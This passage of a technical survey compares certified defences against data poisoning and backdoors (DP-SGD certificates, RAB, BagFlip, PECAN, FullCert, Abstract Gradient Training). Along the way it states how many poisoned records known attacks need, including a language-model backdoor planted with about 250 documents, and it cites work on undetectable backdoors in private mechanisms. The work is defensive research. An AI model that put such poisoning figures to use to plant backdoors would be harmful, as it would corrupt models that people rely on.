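The noise in training has the same flaw. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, showed that an attacker who sees a noisy gradient can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the batch. The attacker separately subtracts the gradients expected with and without the record from the noisy gradient, then checks which remainder the noise generator could have produced. The attack succeeded up to 92.56% of the time against DP-SGD in Opacus, the library that Saxena and colleagues later used.

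In such cases, the real outputs are easier to tell apart than the dominating pair, so the calculated privacy profile is too low for the software that runs. This invalidates the proof, but it may hardly affect real predictions. Jin and colleagues' attack targeted privacy. To change a label this way, an attacker would need a network whose prediction depends on the last digits of its weights.

Opacus now has a "secure mode" that makes the noise harder to analyse. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) says that such measures help but don't remove the mismatch between continuous noise and finite precision. Noise drawn from a discrete distribution avoids the mismatch. Jin and colleagues found that the time needed to draw this noise can reveal its size, but that leak affects privacy, not a vote on a label. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*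 (2026) describes the same gap between proof and program for Laplace noise, another common choice. A defender must also trust whoever supplies the noise generator, because *GPM* (2025) shows how to plant undetectable backdoors in differentially private mechanisms.

### How many poisons attacks use

With 1,000 agreeing models, the CIFAR-10 certificate covers about 50 changes. The table compares this with the sizes of attacks from the literature. Attacks defined as a share of the data are scaled to 50,000 training images.

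| Attack | Poisoned records | Distance R |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model backdoor | 250 added | 250 |
| Universal backdoor, 0.15% of the data | 75 altered | 150 |
| White square, 5% of the data | 2,500 altered | 5,000 |
| Altered ships of Mehra and colleagues | 5,000 altered | 10,000 |

All of these exceed the limit, the smallest by a factor of three. Models trained with DP-SGD might still withstand some of them, but the certificate cannot guarantee it. The comparison with the language-model attack is also only approximate, because documents and images are different kinds of record.

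Covering 250 changes on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models would require σ_train to be about 14.5 instead of 3, and all the models would still have to agree. The alternative is more data. If the batch size, noise and number of epochs stay the same, the Gaussian approximation gives a shift per record of

√(batch size × epochs / number of records) / σ_train.

The largest certified R therefore grows with the square root of the size of the training set. With 1.2 million images, about as many as ImageNet has, 1,000 agreeing models could certify around 250 changes. This figure is extrapolated from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it.

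Whether more data helps the defender depends on how the number of poisons an attack needs grows with the dataset. If about 250 are enough at any dataset size, as in the language-model experiments, a defender with enough data can eventually certify against that many. Those experiments also found this pattern in fine-tuning, the stage the certificate protects. If an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, the gap between the number needed and the number certified widens as the dataset grows. For example, 0.15% of 1.2 million pictures is 1,800, which is seven times the certified number even if each poison counts only once.

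The number of training runs makes the method impractical for large language models. The largest model in the poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. A certificate based on 1,000 votes would require 1,000 such runs, each with clipped and noisy gradients.

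## Joint certificates that do not use differential privacy

DP-SGD masks the effect of poisoned records by adding noise to the gradients. A defender can instead add noise to the training data and train as usual, or use no noise and compute bounds that hold for every model the poisoning could have produced. Researchers have built certificates in both ways since 2020. Most of them don't cover an attacker who adds or removes R training records and perturbs the test input within an ℓ2 bound. They cover other kinds of attack, so their results are hard to compare directly with those for DP-SGD.

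### Random flips of pixels and labels

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, combine every pixel and label in the training set and every pixel of the test image into one list of values. They keep each value with probability 0.9 and otherwise replace it with a different random value, then train a network on the noisy data and use it to classify the noisy test image. The attacker may change a limited number of values anywhere in the list, so the certificate covers joint attacks.

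In an experiment with 100 black-and-white training digits, all 1s or 7s, the method trained 10,000 two-layer networks and certified 36% of 1,000 test digits against two changed values.

This set-up could not have certified robustness to three changes. The noise keeps a black pixel black with probability 0.9 and turns a white pixel black with probability 0.1. One changed pixel can make an outcome nine times more or less likely, and each further change can multiply this factor by nine again. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, p1 has to exceed 0.944 for one change, 0.9938 for two and 0.999314 for three. Even if all 10,000 models predict the same class, the lower bound on p1 at α = 0.001 is 0.999309, just below the threshold for three changes.

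A white 3×3 square changes nine pixels in the test picture alone. The certificate also does not cover added or removed records, because the list has a fixed length. Wang, Cao and colleagues concluded that the method works in theory but has limited effectiveness, and that certifying against backdoors needs new techniques.

### Gaussian noise on the training pictures

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_in to every training picture and train a model on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise, typically 1,000 times, and let the models vote. If the attacker adds a pattern δ to r training pictures, the label stays the same as long as

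‖δ‖₂·√r < (σ_in/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

This is the radius of Cohen and colleagues, applied to the whole training set instead of one picture.

Saxena and colleagues write that RAB does not capture joint perturbations. They are right about this certificate, but the theorem behind it is more general. It allows independent noise on the training set and the test picture, and an attacker who shifts both. Its condition has the same form as f(1 − p1) + f(p2) > 1, the one that Lyu and colleagues later connected to differential privacy. With Gaussian noise in both places, it would give

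r‖δ‖₂²/σ_in² + ρ²/σ_test² < ¼·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))²,

an ellipse like the one for DP-SGD. The joint theory for noisy data therefore existed in 2020. Numerical composition became necessary for training methods such as DP-SGD, whose noise has no such simple formula.

Weber and colleagues used the theorem differently. In their certificate, only the training pictures carry smoothing noise, and both sides of the comparison use the same triggered test picture. The certificate guarantees that a model trained without the pattern would give the triggered picture the same label, but not that the clean picture would also get that label.

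Their models receive a noisy test picture only to improve accuracy. A network trained on noisy pictures classifies clean ones badly, so each model adds a fixed noise vector to its input, generated from a random seed computed from the model's file. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, from around 20% to around 80% at small radii. If the defender drew this noise independently for each model, the same kind of vote would support the joint condition.

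RAB's certificate also does not limit the damage from wrong labels, because the comparison model is trained on images without the pattern but with the attacker's labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still be vulnerable to label flipping.

In their experiments, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% of ImageNette. The trigger pattern had a norm of 0.1. They measured certified accuracy only on triggered pictures that fooled an ordinary model, and it was about 24% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, with 200 ResNet-18 models, it ranged from 9% to 16% depending on the pattern. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than four percentage points.

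The certificate bounds the total norm of the changes, which limits how many pictures it can cover. With σ_in = 0.2 and 1,000 agreeing models, the bound is 0.49, enough for a pattern of norm 0.1 in 24 pictures. With σ_in = 0.5, the setting for MNIST, the bound is 1.23, too small to cover a white 3×3 square of norm 3 in a single picture. The DP-SGD certificate, by contrast, covers any change to a record, but only for a few records.

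RAB needs neither sampling nor repeated training for K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a test input the most common label among the K most similar training examples. Weber and colleagues derived an algorithm that computes the exact class probabilities of these classifiers under Gaussian noise, so the certificate holds with certainty. The method certified 33% to 42% of triggered inputs on a small spam dataset, but less than 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

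Saxena and colleagues place Cert-SSBD, a 2025 method by Qiao and colleagues, in the same category as RAB. It sets a separate noise level for each sample instead of using one σ_in for all. As with the varying inference noise of Sun and colleagues, this may suit some images better, but the proof must account for an attacker who also changes an image's noise level.

### Random subsets combined with flips

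*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with random flips. It trains each model on a small random sample of the training data in which some pixels and labels have been randomly changed, and it also randomly changes some pixels of the test image. The attacker may change up to s values in each of up to r training records and in the test image.

Sampling keeps most altered records away from any one model. If each model trains on 100 of the 60,000 MNIST pictures and the attacker has altered 0.5% of them, about 61% of the samples contain no altered picture. With bagging alone, the certificate has to count the models trained on the other 39% as wrong. BagFlip also randomly flips values in the sampled data, after which an altered picture may look the same as the original, so the attacker gains less from it.

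The certificate again follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but there are far too many possible noisy samples to enumerate. Zhang and colleagues group the samples by how many altered records they contain and how much closer their noisy values are to the altered data than to the clean data. All samples in a group have the same likelihood ratio, so the calculation needs a table with only one entry per group. They also skip groups with many altered records, because these are very unlikely, and count their probability against the defender. This cut the preparation time for MNIST from 85 hours to 2. Training the 1,000 models took 16 hours. The method of Wang, Cao and colleagues would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the same table.

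The next table compares certified accuracy under joint attacks. The attacker may change one pixel in the test image and one in each poisoned training image. In the first row, the attacker may instead change a training record's label.

| Task | Training pictures altered | Earlier method | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 0.5% | Wang, Cao and colleagues: 0% | 60% |
| MNIST digits 0 and 1 | 3% | Weber and colleagues: 0% | 92% |
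| Two CIFAR-10 classes | 0.2% | Weber and colleagues: 0% | 29% |

The comparison with RAB favours BagFlip. Turning one black pixel white is the smallest possible change by pixel count, but its ℓ2 norm is 1, ten times that of the patterns in the RAB experiments.

The number of models BagFlip needs quickly becomes impractical as triggers grow. Suppose the noise keeps each black or white pixel with probability 0.8 and p1 is 0.95. Changing one pixel of the test picture could then reduce the top class's share to as little as 80%, and changing two could reduce it to 35%. Even with clean training data, certifying against changes to a nine-pixel square in the test picture would require p1 to exceed 0.9999, which takes about 85,000 models that all agree.

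BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware dataset. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) later explained in *PECAN* that BagFlip adds more noise to the training data than these datasets can tolerate.

### A proof for every partition

Instead of noise, PECAN uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes a network's label. PECAN trains one model per partition, as DPA does, and runs the verifier on every model for each test picture. If the verifier finds no proof for a model, that model abstains.

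Let N1 be the number of verified votes for the top class, N2 the number of verified votes for the runner-up and N3 the number of abstentions. The certificate covers up to

R = (N1 − N2 − N3)/2

added or removed records, rounded down and with the same tie-break as DPA. It assumes the worst about every abstaining model, namely that the perturbation turns its vote to the runner-up.

In the earlier example with 95 votes for "ship" and 5 for "truck", DPA alone certified 45 changes. If the verifier confirms 85 of the "ship" votes and all the "truck" votes, PECAN certifies (85 − 5 − 10)/2 = 35 changes together with any allowed perturbation. Each unverified "ship" vote lowers the number of certified changes by one.

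Since training and verification are deterministic, this guarantee is certain, and the defender can reuse the models for any number of test pictures. The method also works with different verifiers for different kinds of trigger. For most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, which bounds a network's outputs over all allowed pictures. Its bounds are wider than the true range, so it sometimes fails to verify a robust model. They therefore also trained the networks with CROWN-IBP, which tightens the bounds but replaces ordinary training.

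When the attacker could change one feature per example, PECAN certified more test inputs than BagFlip on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, with similar ordinary accuracy. PECAN computed certificates in seconds, while BagFlip took hours. The networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had only four fully connected layers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against real attacks. It reduced the average success rate of BadNets, a backdoor that uses small image patches, from 90.24% to 0.67%, and that of a malware backdoor from 66.37% to 2.19%. However, an attack counts as successful only if PECAN gives the wrong label with a sufficiently large certificate, so it counts as a failure when PECAN abstains and the user gets no answer. A low success rate therefore does not imply that most triggered inputs received the right label.

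### One training step with intervals

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) certifies a single model without splitting the data. The attacker may change every pixel of the training pictures and the test picture by up to a small amount. FullCert replaces each number in the training computation with an interval that contains all the values an attack could produce, so every weight of the trained network is an interval. The defender then passes an interval version of the test picture through this network. The certificate holds if every possible output has the same label.

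In a simple example of a training step, a model with one weight θ predicts θx. Its loss is ½(θx − 1)², the learning rate is 0.1 and the initial weight is 0.5. The attacker can set the only training input x to any value from 0.9 to 1.1.

1. *Forward pass.* The prediction θx lies between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. *Error.* The difference θx − 1 lies between −0.55 and −0.45.
3. *Backward pass.* The gradient is x(θx − 1). Multiplying the two intervals gives a range from −0.605 to −0.405.
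4. *Update.* Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient puts the new weight between 0.5405 and 0.5605.

This interval contains every weight the attacker could produce, but it is 40 times as wide as the true range. The input x appears twice in the gradient, and interval arithmetic lets it be 1.1 in one place and 0.9 in the other. With the same x in both places, the gradient lies between −0.5 and −0.495.

The error grows with each step. A larger θ has a larger gradient, so real training reduces it more, and for a given x the difference between two values of θ shrinks by about a tenth per step. Interval arithmetic ignores this link. It subtracts the largest gradient from the smallest weight and the smallest gradient from the largest weight, so the widths of the weight and gradient intervals add. After ten steps, the computed interval for θ is 0.32 wide, while the true range is about 0.05 wide.

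Lorenz and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training can diverge once the interval for a weight includes its best value. The gradient can then be positive or negative, so the interval expands on both sides. In the example, this happens at the tenth step. Shorter training leaves fewer steps for the intervals to grow and gives the attacker less influence. In one test, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1 increased certified accuracy from 71% to 75%, probably because training needed fewer steps.

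The main experiments used three-layer networks. On Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half-circles, FullCert certified 75% of test points against changes of up to 0.001. On MNIST digits 1 and 7, it certified 60% against changes of up to 0.0001, where guessing would get about half right. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level, too small to store in an ordinary image file. Pretraining the network on up to 100 clean examples raised certified accuracy, but the defender then has to trust those examples.

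Larger changes widen the intervals further. With two-layer networks on Two-Moons, average certified accuracy fell from 84% at changes of 0.0001 to 37% at 0.1, and some training runs failed to converge.

### Tighter bounds on the trained weights

FullCert assumes that the attacker slightly alters existing records. Abstract Gradient Training, an algorithm from *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), also computes a range for every weight, but allows up to k added or removed records. For each batch, it bounds the worst effect these records could have on the update. The initial weights and training settings are fixed. The algorithm clips gradients, but not by their ℓ2 norm as DP-SGD does. The paper uses bounds on training to make a model's predictions private, whereas the DP-SGD certificate starts from private training and derives robustness bounds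 from it.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to poisoning and to unlearning, the removal of a record's influence from a trained model. Its experiments include MNIST, 97,477 retinal scans, 31,573 driving images and about two million household electricity records. Bounds on the weights alone certify only against poisoning, so to cover a joint attack, the defender also has to pass all the allowed test perturbations through the network, as FullCert does.

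An optimisation solver can give narrower ranges than interval arithmetic. The defender writes the training step as a set of equations, and the solver finds the smallest and largest weight that satisfy them. In the one-weight example, the solver would use the same x throughout and find the exact range. In a network with ReLU activations, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer program with yes-or-no variables. The number of on-off combinations doubles with each added neuron. Solving each training step separately keeps the problem smaller, but it loses the links between steps if the defender carries over only a separate range for each weight.

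*Abstract Gradient Training* includes fast bounds and slower optimisation-based ones. It computes the slower bounds with Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer and related problems, and allows up to an hour for each subproblem. A full training run has many steps, so this level of precision is practical only for small problems.

A barrier certificate, a tool from control theory, could avoid computing the range of weights at each step. The defender looks for a function B(t, θ) of the step number t and the weights θ that is at most zero for the initial weights, never increases in a training step on any allowed dataset, and is positive after the last step for all weights that give the clean test picture a different label. Training can then never end at such weights, which proves robustness to poisoning. To cover joint attacks, B must also be positive after the last step for all weights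 that mislabel at least one allowed perturbation of the picture. Finding B and checking these properties is difficult for a network with many weights.

### Comparison with DP-SGD and inference noise

The table compares the joint certificate for DP-SGD with the main alternatives. "High probability" means the defender estimates class probabilities from a limited number of models.

| Method | Allowed change to the training data | Allowed change to the test input | Guarantee | Largest networks tested | Training |
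|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with inference noise | Add or remove R records | ℓ2 norm up to ρ | High probability | ResNet-18 | Clipped, noisy gradients |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Change a few pixels or labels in total | Counts towards the same total | High probability | Two-layer network | Ordinary, on noisy data |
| *RAB* | Alter pictures slightly, with labels unchanged | None in the certificate used | High probability | ResNet-18 | Ordinary, on noisy pictures |
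| *BagFlip* | Alter r records, usually in a few values each | A few values | High probability | Same networks as RAB where compared | Ordinary, on small noisy samples |
| *PECAN* | Add or remove R records | Whatever the verifier can handle | Certain | Four-layer networks with CROWN-IBP | Usually adapted to the verifier |
| *FullCert* | Alter every value very slightly | Alter every value very slightly | Certain | Three-layer network | Ordinary, with bounds computed alongside |

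The first column of changes matters most for the company that scrapes pictures from the web, because an outsider who uploads new pictures adds records to the dataset. Only DP-SGD, PECAN and Abstract Gradient Training cover added records directly. The methods that limit how far each record may change suit a defender who knows the size of the dataset and fears subtle tampering with existing files.

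To see the differences more clearly, suppose an attacker turns one black pixel white in 20 MNIST training images, leaves their labels unchanged, and later makes the same pixel white in a test image.

- For DP-SGD, the distance is R = 40 and the perturbation has norm 1. With the MNIST settings at 8 epochs and 1,000 agreeing models, the Gaussian approximation gives a certificate only if σ_test is at least about 0.6.
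- The method of Wang, Cao and colleagues would have to cover 21 changed pixels, far more than two.
- For RAB, the total norm of the training changes is √20, or about 4.5, compared with a limit of 1.23.
- BagFlip handles this kind of attack well. On the digits 0 and 1, it certified over 95% of test pictures even with 1.5% of the training pictures altered.
- PECAN can certify the prediction if the verified votes for the top class outnumber the runner-up's votes and the abstentions by at least 80, apart from ties.
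- FullCert cannot cover the attack, because the white pixel changes by 1 instead of 0.0001.

The order would be different for a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, which can have a small ℓ2 norm but change hundreds of pixels. Gaussian noise suits this kind of change, but a method that counts pixels fails against it. Lorenz and colleagues similarly found, when they compared FullCert with BagFlip, that each method did well against the attack it was designed for and that neither guarantee held for the other attack.

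Methods that treat the network as a black box can use large models because their proofs depend only on the noise and the votes. RAB and the DP-SGD certificate, for example, both work with ResNet-18. RAB can also use any training algorithm, since the noise is added to the data before training. PECAN and FullCert instead bound the computations inside the network, and these bounds loosen as the network grows. In one series of FullCert tests, certified accuracy rose to 79% with 30 neurons per layer and then fell to 63% with 40.

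The deterministic guarantees take much less training than the probabilistic ones. DP-SGD, RAB and BagFlip need about 1,000 models for a useful lower bound on p1. PECAN also trains many models, but it trains each on a separate partition, so together they process each record as often as a single ordinary model would. FullCert trains one model with intervals, which took about 15 times as long as ordinary training on Two-Moons and about five times as long per epoch on MNIST.
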